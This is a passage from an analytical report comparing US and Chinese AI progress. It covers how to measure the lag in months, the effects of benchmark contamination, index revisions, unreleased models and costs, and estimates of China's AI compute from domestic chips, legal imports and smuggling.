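Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as equal to any American model scoring up to 145.60. The American line passed that score when o3 came out on 16 April. From then to 11 December is 239 days, a lag of just under eight months. Strictly, the analyst should use the best Chinese model to date, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 145.28, but the answer is the same because Qwen3-Max was also more than a point below o3. GPT-5.2 Pro's score doesn't affect the calculation.

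Some analysts measure the gap from an earlier date, the release of the last American model that the Chinese one has matched. Here that model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and using its release date adds about three weeks to the gap. Epoch probably uses this method in practice, since the method fits the minimum gap of four months that Epoch reports.

The error bars affect the lag much more than the starting date does. If DeepSeek-V3.2's true score is at the top of its range, it has also caught up with o3 and Grok 4, and the lag is only four months. If its true score is at the bottom, the lag is at least eight and a half months. Because the American line rises in steps, a tiny change in a score can move the lag by months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as level with o3, and the lag would have been five months.

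When Epoch refitted the index with more data in 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose to 146.46, within a point of both o3 and Grok 4. The same rule now gives a lag of about four months for the same day in December.

Estimating the lag from one model's error bar is flawed because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. Their errors are therefore partly correlated, and an error that raises the Chinese score may raise the American ones too. To account for this, Epoch AI's 2026 work resamples its test results at random many times, refits the whole index each time, and compares the models within each refit.

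### The sawtooth between releases

Between Chinese releases, the lag grows by a day every day. It drops suddenly when a Chinese model passes another step of the American line, which produces a sawtooth pattern over time.

On the December 2025 scores, China's lag fell to 3.3 months on 25 July 2025, when Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 145.26. The Chinese models that followed scored about the same, so by 31 December the lag had grown to 8.5 months. Someone who measured the lag in July would have found China closing in, but by New Year would have found a comfortable American lead.

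American releases do not immediately change the lag. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both came out during those months, and each widened the gap in points on launch day but affected the lag only later, because the next Chinese model had a higher score to match. Most people write about the gap on launch days, so they see the lag at its lowest when a Chinese model comes out, or the gap in points at its widest when an American one does.

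Averaging over many days solves the problem. If Chinese developers release a record-breaking model every P months, and each one is L months behind on the day it appears, the average lag is

average lag = L + P/2.

When L is 3.3 months and P is five, the average gap is 5.8 months, well above the launch-day figure. Yaroslavvb's figures are all for the gap on launch day, which is one reason they tend to be lower than Epoch's average for China.

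### Lag and catch-up time

The lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the follower will need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from the follower's current level to the leader's.

Suppose both sides gain one point a month and the follower is six points behind, so the lag and the catch-up time are both six months. Now suppose the leader doubles its speed.

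| Months after the speed-up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 144 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 156 | 147 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 162 | 150 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 174 | 156 | 18 | 9 | 18 |

If the leader doubles its speed, the lag doesn't change for the first six months, because the follower is still repeating progress that the leader made at the old speed. The catch-up time doubles over the same period. If the leader halves its speed instead, as it would under pacing, then after six months it has 153 points against the follower's 150. The lag is still six months, but the follower needs only three to catch up, so a government that watched only the lag would notice the danger late.

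Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, a score of 159.35, compared with 151.60 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released three days earlier. American models had passed Kimi K2.6's level in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was about five months. In those five months, however, the top American score had risen by more than nine points. Chinese developers had been improving their top score by about 0.9 points a month over the previous year. At that rate, they would need nearly nine months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score, or seven at their slightly faster average pace since May 2024.

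The catch-up time is the more useful number for pacing, because it is how long the American lead would last if American companies stopped completely. The starting lead in the pacing formula is also different from the lag. It is the gap in points divided by the normal American gain per month. That gain was about one point, so the starting lead in April 2026 was nearly eight months.

Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used data from METR to compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, and that task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the lag equals 0.8 of a doubling, which open models would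 cover in just over three months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The more basic difficulty is that a different side is moving faster on each of the two scales, so an analyst should calculate catch-up time on both.

### What the main estimates compare

Epoch's seven-month figure for China is the average of the gap on each day from 2023 to December 2025. The longest gap was 14 months, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched it until May 2024. That gap raises the average, so the average is a poor guide to the gap at the end of 2025.

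Epoch AI estimates a shorter gap for open-weight models. In October 2025, it put their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months, partly because the comparison includes American open models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for part of 2024, which no Chinese model has done on this index. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and Epoch's estimate for January to May was four months.

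That four-month figure also depends on a generous definition of catching up. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap would be six months.

The most recent figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies had improved their defences against distillation.

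Two of the best-known figures for the American lead are percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put it at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put it at 3% in October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

| Source | Date or period | Who trails whom | Scale and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
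| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese behind American | ECI, daily average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open behind closed | ECI, average over score levels | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open behind closed | ECI, daily average | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind closed | Artificial Analysis index, launch day | 3.4 months |
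| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open behind closed | METR task lengths, fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed | Days since closed models had the same score | 93 days |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Chinese behind American | Arena votes, difference in score | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | October 2026 | Chinese behind American | LiveBench, difference in score | 3% |

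### How 3% and seven months can describe the same gap

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3% of the higher score. To convert that gap into months, an analyst has to know how quickly the best American score was rising. The gap is about seven months of progress if the score was rising by a third of a point a month, but only about five weeks if it was rising by two points a month.

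Many models can also fall within a small gap. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese.

The gap in percentage points tends to shrink as models approach the top of a test, even if the follower isn't catching up. If two developers improve along the same S-shaped curve seven months apart, the follower might score 43% when the leader scores 60%. When the leader reaches 95%, the follower is at 90%. The gap has fallen from 17 points to five, but the follower is still seven months behind.

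Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had narrowed from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in October. The S-curve probably explains only part of this, because a score of 83 leaves room for improvement. The October figure was also measured shortly after DeepSeek released a much better model.

Stanford's figure, an American lead of 2.7%, has a different problem because it depends on where the rating scale starts. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview had 1,464. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That prediction depends only on the difference in points, so adding 1,000 to every rating wouldn't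 change it, but the American lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

The same data allow a rough estimate of the lag in months. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap is about five months, close to what Epoch found for the same spring. Yet Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", and Rogelberg (2026) reported a similar message in Fortune, in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. A reader who saw only the 2.7% figure could not tell that the lead was about five months.

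On Arena, where people vote on models' answers, American and Chinese models have traded the top place several times since early 2025, whereas on the ECI every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models do better in these votes than they do as tests get harder. The Arena result matters more if the strategy is about selling chatbots, and the ECI result matters more if it is about building the most capable system.

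A large percentage gap can also mislead. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which put the Chinese model 28% behind. A few weeks later, Raschka measured its lag at three months. If both measurements are right, American models had improved very quickly during the autumn, and Kimi's catch-up time was probably much longer than its lag.

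### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The analyst should choose a scale that fits the strategy before looking at the results. A general index such as the ECI suits a pacing strategy, which concerns overall capability. It could mislead an analyst testing a cyber defence strategy, because Tom's Hardware reports that recent Chinese models fall short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity. A test of an adoption strategy should compare the models that ordinary companies can afford to run. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score.

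Measuring the lag on at least two scales is safer. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a trend on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the open-weight lag would reach zero on 3 December. The average lag across 18 separate tests showed no such trend and stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of three months.

A report of the gap should give the date, the scale and its version, and the names of the models. It should put the lag on that day next to an average over several months, and then add the catch-up time. A percentage can go in as well, provided the months are next to it. Anyone using the figure should also remember that it describes public models on mostly public tests. For April 2026, the report might read:

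Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the American frontier on 23 April 2026, three days after its release, according to Epoch's fit of the ECI that spring. Open-weight models had been four to six months behind on average since January, depending on how Epoch treats near-ties. At their recent pace, Chinese developers would need seven to nine months to match GPT-5.5 Pro.

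## Correcting for what public scores miss

Relying on public models and mostly public tests distorts the measured gap between the United States and China, as do test revisions, differences in running costs and the choice of which Chinese model to count. Some of these make China look closer than it is, and others make it look further behind.

### Tests that developers can train on

Test questions published on the internet can end up in a model's training data. The model then partly remembers the answers, and its score overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can also get an inflated score without any leak, by training heavily on tasks that resemble a well-known test. All developers probably do some of this, so it shrinks the measured gap only if the follower does more of it than the leader. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, whose questions stay private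 so that developers can't train on them.

Researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 and found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. They divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, and each counted as a gap of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such gaps. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changes the result for the period since mid-2024.

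Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the private and public tests measure different skills. All three reasoning tests were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as an effect of keeping the tests private. Some closed developers also had an advantage on the private tests, which would make the gap on those tests look too large. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers.

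The difference can be even wider for a single model. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores:

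| Test | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
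| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |

CAISI used nine tests in five fields and gave each field equal weight. It then estimated each model's capability with a simpler variant of the ECI formula, in which every question separates strong and weak models equally sharply. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

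CAISI isn't neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, and it announced its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". But this time, as precautions, it committed to a set of tests in advance, gave competing models the same budgets, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. Its choice of fields still affects the result, since hacking counts for a fifth of the total and DeepSeek's model is weak at it. A fixed budget can also hurt a model that needs to write more before answering.

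The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates combines contamination, difficulty and selection. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pattern of scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are close to the leaders on exam questions and far behind on PortBench and hacking. Since the hacking test isn't held out, the reason may be that weaker models from either country fall further behind on long, difficult tasks. DeepSeek also chose which tests to put in its report, and any developer would choose flattering ones.

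A reasonable correction for a lag measured only on public tests is to multiply it by about 1.8, the ratio of nine months to five months in the comparison of 17 benchmarks. The ends of that comparison's ranges give ratios from 1.3 to 2.5. CAISI's ratio of four is too high for general use because few independent indices are as selective as a developer's own report.

### How testers run the models

Testers who want to hide their questions from a Chinese developer often run its models through outside hosting companies. Some hosts configure a model badly, which lowers its score and makes the U.S. lead look larger. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends.

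A tester can also fail to get a model to perform as well as it can. Britain's AI Security Institute made no special effort to tune the open models it tested for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An army or a criminal group would make that effort. There is no good estimate of how many months these problems add to the measured gap, but an allowance of half a month seems fair when the tester has checked the setup.

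### Skills that lag by different amounts

An accurate overall lag can still be wrong for the skill a strategy depends on. Epoch AI found open models four months behind on its general index in early 2026. Its research collection, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

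Only one model's public scores can be compared with AISI's tests. Yaroslavvb found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index at its release in June 2026, while AISI put it four to seven months behind in cyber skills. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One attack requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven on this network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them. The networks also have no defenders.

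AISI also found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025. The gap in the comparison of 17 benchmarks had grown since January 2025, but that comparison covers a mixture of skills rather than just hacking, so the two findings can both be true. AISI also matched the Chinese models with American ones from before April 2026. Its estimate of the lag therefore doesn't reflect Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which that month made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months in October may be an early sign that the cyber gap was widening again, although Epoch used different tests.

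Kimi K3, which ranked third for general intelligence in July 2026, was particularly uneven in its abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published that month by the two governments' institutes, included ExploitBench, which gives a model a software flaw and tests whether it can build a complete attack. Kimi K3 reportedly scored 32.2% on cyber tasks, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. To convert that gap into months, an analyst would need the date when an American model first passed 32.2%.

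Moonshot may have closed much of this gap by October. On Moonshot's own test of recently discovered flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 90.5%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. CAISI's evaluation shows why a developer's own test is weak evidence. Still, Epoch's October figure came out before Moonshot planned to release the new model's parameters.

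A cyber defence strategy should start from the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch measured, which no correction to a general index can replace. It should also account for what the follower can already do, because a model half a year behind can still be good enough to produce working attacks. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. AISI's results suggest that he was early, since the best open model it tested that summer matched only models from before Mythos. But by late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users.

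### Changes to the index

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 and 47 in late November. The score fell because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index between the two dates, not because the model got worse.

The 55 fits the company's own records. kv.by reports that it was 11 points above the older Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists at 44. Version 5 of the index appeared on 28 October, and *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a score of 46 on it. By late November the score was a point higher. Small repairs to the index can have that effect. Artificial Analysis reported that one such repair in August helped raise Claude Opus 5 from 61 to 63.

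| Index version | Date in 2026 | Weight on private tests | Leader | Best Kimi model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | July | 20% | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Kimi K3: 57 | 4 |
| 4.3 | October | over 40% | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 5 | 28 October | 60% | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| 5.0.1 | late November | 60% | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

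The middle two rows compare the same two models in the same month. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its 58 points while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost nine, so the revision alone quadrupled the gap. Kimi K3 fell even further, from 57 points in July to 44 in October. It can't have more than 32 on version 5, since IT之家 reports that as the highest score for any model whose parameters were already public.

Artificial Analysis (2026) began moving weight to private tests in September to stop developers from gaming the index. IT之家 concludes that version 5 removed points that some models had gained from public question banks. That is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the largest gaps are on two tests that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* doesn't list as private. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science,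 Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Conversely, Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 in July on a fully private test of office work, although it took about 2.5 times as long per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

The age of the tests may matter as much as their privacy. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory introduces a new kind of ability and closing as others learn to do the same. If so, an index of old tests will show a smaller gap than an index of new ones. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, fits this pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists the model at 85.0% on version 2.1 of the test and 12.6% on version 4.0. Three months after Kimi K3, its successor scored about 66% on version 4.0, level with the best American model. Outsiders can't tell how much of that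 gain came from general improvement and how much from practice on similar tasks.

An analyst should therefore compare models only within one version of an index, and recalculate older lags when the version changes. Comparing October's 55 with November's 47 would make it look as if Chinese AI had got worse. The ECI is safer for trends over several years, as is the similar Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched with version 5 and presents by country in its *AI Trends*. If two versions give different lags for the same day, the difference helps show how uncertain the lag is.

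### Models that the public can't use

A chart of public releases omits models that developers withhold from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Artificial Analysis describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as the first public model of the same class. For about two months, the most capable American model was missing from the public record. Anthropic must also have had the model for some time before April.

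If American developers hold their models back for h(US) months and Chinese developers for h(CN) months, the lag between their private models is

private lag = public lag + h(US) − h(CN).

The private lag equals the public lag plus the American release delay minus the Chinese one. Suppose the public lag is three months and American developers wait two months to release their models. The private lag is then five months if Chinese developers release theirs immediately, and three months if they also wait two months.

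Outsiders know little about h(CN). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and planned to publish the parameters on 4 November, so the public could use the model before they could download it. Anthropic's report of growing secrecy at Chinese laboratories suggests that h(CN) is above zero but doesn't give its length.

Whether to include private models depends on the strategy being tested. They matter most if a single capability decides the contest, because the company that has it could use it without selling it. They also matter for cyber defence when defenders get early access, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. Companies can't adopt models that aren't for sale, so tests of a strategy based on adoption should use the public lag.

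### Which Chinese model to count

The best Chinese model is often not the best open-weight model, and using the best open-weight model to measure China's progress makes China look further behind. On 28 October 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were still unpublished, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leader on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best open-weight models were 26 points behind. In June, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max led the Chinese models in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) with 56.6 points, compared with 51.5 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

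The open version of a model can also be less capable than the developer's own version. Moonshot said it would remove cybersecurity material from the training of the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the score on Moonshot's own test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Analysts should measure the open version when a strategy is concerned with criminals, but when it is concerned with the Chinese state, they should assume that the state can get the stronger version.

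### What each answer costs

Published scores usually come from a model's most expensive setting. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Few users can pay the higher price for everything they do, so the gap they experience depends on their budget.

Chinese models are often cheaper, though less consistently than they are reputed to be. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.94 for the much stronger Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's advantage is smaller against an American model of similar ability. CAISI found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

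The savings matter most where a user can try many times and check the results automatically, as an attacker often can. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt by the American model cost about as much as 45 by the Chinese one. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and each is independent, it has a 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%, chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that lacks the necessary skill may fail every time. A lower price therefore narrows the gap mainly on tasks that the cheaper model can sometimes complete.

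Because there is no sound way to convert cost into months of lag, an analyst should report the cost per task next to the lag and repeat the lag calculation with only the models that fit the user's budget.

### From three months to a range

Raschka's lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about three months, comes from Artificial Analysis scores. If these are scores on the current index, private tests already supply about 60% of the weight, and multiplying the whole lag by 1.8 would correct it too much. A rough alternative treats the measured lag as a weighted average. If p is the lag on public tests and r is the ratio of private to public lag, then

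3 = 0.4p + 0.6rp.

If r is 1.8, the lag is 2.0 months on public tests and 3.6 months on private tests. If r is between 1.3 and 2.5, the private lag is between 3.3 and 3.9 months, so this correction adds 0.3 to 0.9 months.

| Step | Low end (months) | High end (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lag | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Training on public tests | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Poor hosting or tuning of Chinese models | −0.5 | 0 |
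| Better Chinese models that are closed or unreleased | −1.0 | 0 |
| Unreleased American models | 0 | +2.0 |
| Corrected lag | 1.8 | 5.9 |

The corrected lag is about two to six months. The two months added for unreleased American models come from the Mythos case, but the deductions of half a month and one month are judgments that an analyst with better information should replace. Each end of the range assumes that every error goes in the same direction, so the true lag is more likely to be near the middle, around four months. A strategy that depends only on public models doesn't need the correction for unreleased ones, which lowers the high end to 3.9 months.

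If the same three months had come from an index made up entirely of public tests, the first correction would be larger and the range would be 2.4 to 9.5 months. Even 9.5 months is less than the 12-month lead that a one-year slowdown requires if China keeps up its pace. That doesn't quite rule out the slowdown, because the starting lead in the pacing formula can be larger than the lag. The analyst has to correct the starting lead for the same errors before comparing it with the required 12 months.

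## Estimating the compute behind the lead

Anthropic attributes China's measured lag behind the United States to having much less compute, though the lag alone doesn't establish the cause. Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, so an analyst has to add up chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Adding up the parts

Chips differ greatly in power, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, and a country's compute is

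compute = number of chips × H100-equivalents per chip.

The unit does not account for memory or software. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with export controls, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet it is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method to count the chips that Chinese companies had acquired or could reach by about the end of 2025.

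| Part | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, shipment figures |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Accounts of Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments, press investigations, simulation |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects, tenders, simulation |
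| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. Its range is wider than it needs to be, because its low end is roughly the sum of the four low ends and its high end is roughly the sum of the four high ends. The true total would be near either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million is more realistic.

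A companion article, the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates how much compute China would need to train and run its models. This estimate is also about 2.8 million, and the two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand-side analyst admits that he or she guessed a lot and that the two estimates could both be wrong by the same amount.

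### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because it would make about a quarter as many chips and each would be about a seventh as powerful on average. That share would be at most 6%, with Huawei at the top of Epoch's range and Nvidia at the bottom.

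Two things limit Huawei's production. One is yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Defects fall at random on the silicon, so a bigger chip is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

In an example from Epoch, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² AI chip would have a yield of only 12%. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 contained two pieces of about 665 mm², and its 2026 chip contains two of about 400 mm². Under the assumptions of Epoch's example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but it leaves less room for circuits on the chip.

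The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Processors themselves are not so scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what Huawei's AI chips needed in its baseline case. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 1.5 million chips by their memory:

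- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It could keep using slower memory, but its published plans show no sign of that. Extending the trend from Huawei's 2026 output therefore assumes a supply of memory that may not exist.

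Anthropic's figures for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027, match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the chip performance in each company's published plans by an estimate of how many chips it would make. The 4% and 2% come from his high scenario, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle scenario assumes half as many chips and gives under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic thus quoted the figures more favourable to China, so its argument is more cautious than it had to be. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is close to the high scenario's, even though it assumes fewer chips.

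Both comparisons leave out several smaller Chinese chip designers and Google, whose chips add substantially to the American total beyond Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

Measuring chips by peak speed also overstates Huawei's compute. DeepSeek's researchers, whom McGuire cites, found that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, whereas ChinaTalk counts it as 77% of one. At 60%, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count equal 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

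### Legal imports and smuggling

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's total, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The largest item is the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China until April 2025. In January 2026, Washington set rules for licensing the much stronger H200, which is about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies could buy almost a million H200s under these rules. The chips have to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the United States can collect a 25% tariff. ChinaTalk left the H200s out of its estimate because nobody had confirmed the orders. If all of them arrived, they would add more than a third to China's total.

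Smuggling is harder to estimate because researchers see only the cases that have been discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports about chips that left the legal supply chain. These chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the biggest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro. Epoch discounts the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, but allows for 10% to 80%. This gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

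The second approach is based on the black market inside China, where journalists had found 70 to 100 dealers. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives 700,000. Combining the two approaches, Epoch estimates 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newest. Using Epoch's figure instead of ChinaTalk's raises China's total from 2.8 million to 3.0 million, a small change given the uncertainty. But a single event can change these estimates substantially. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

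### Capacity rented abroad

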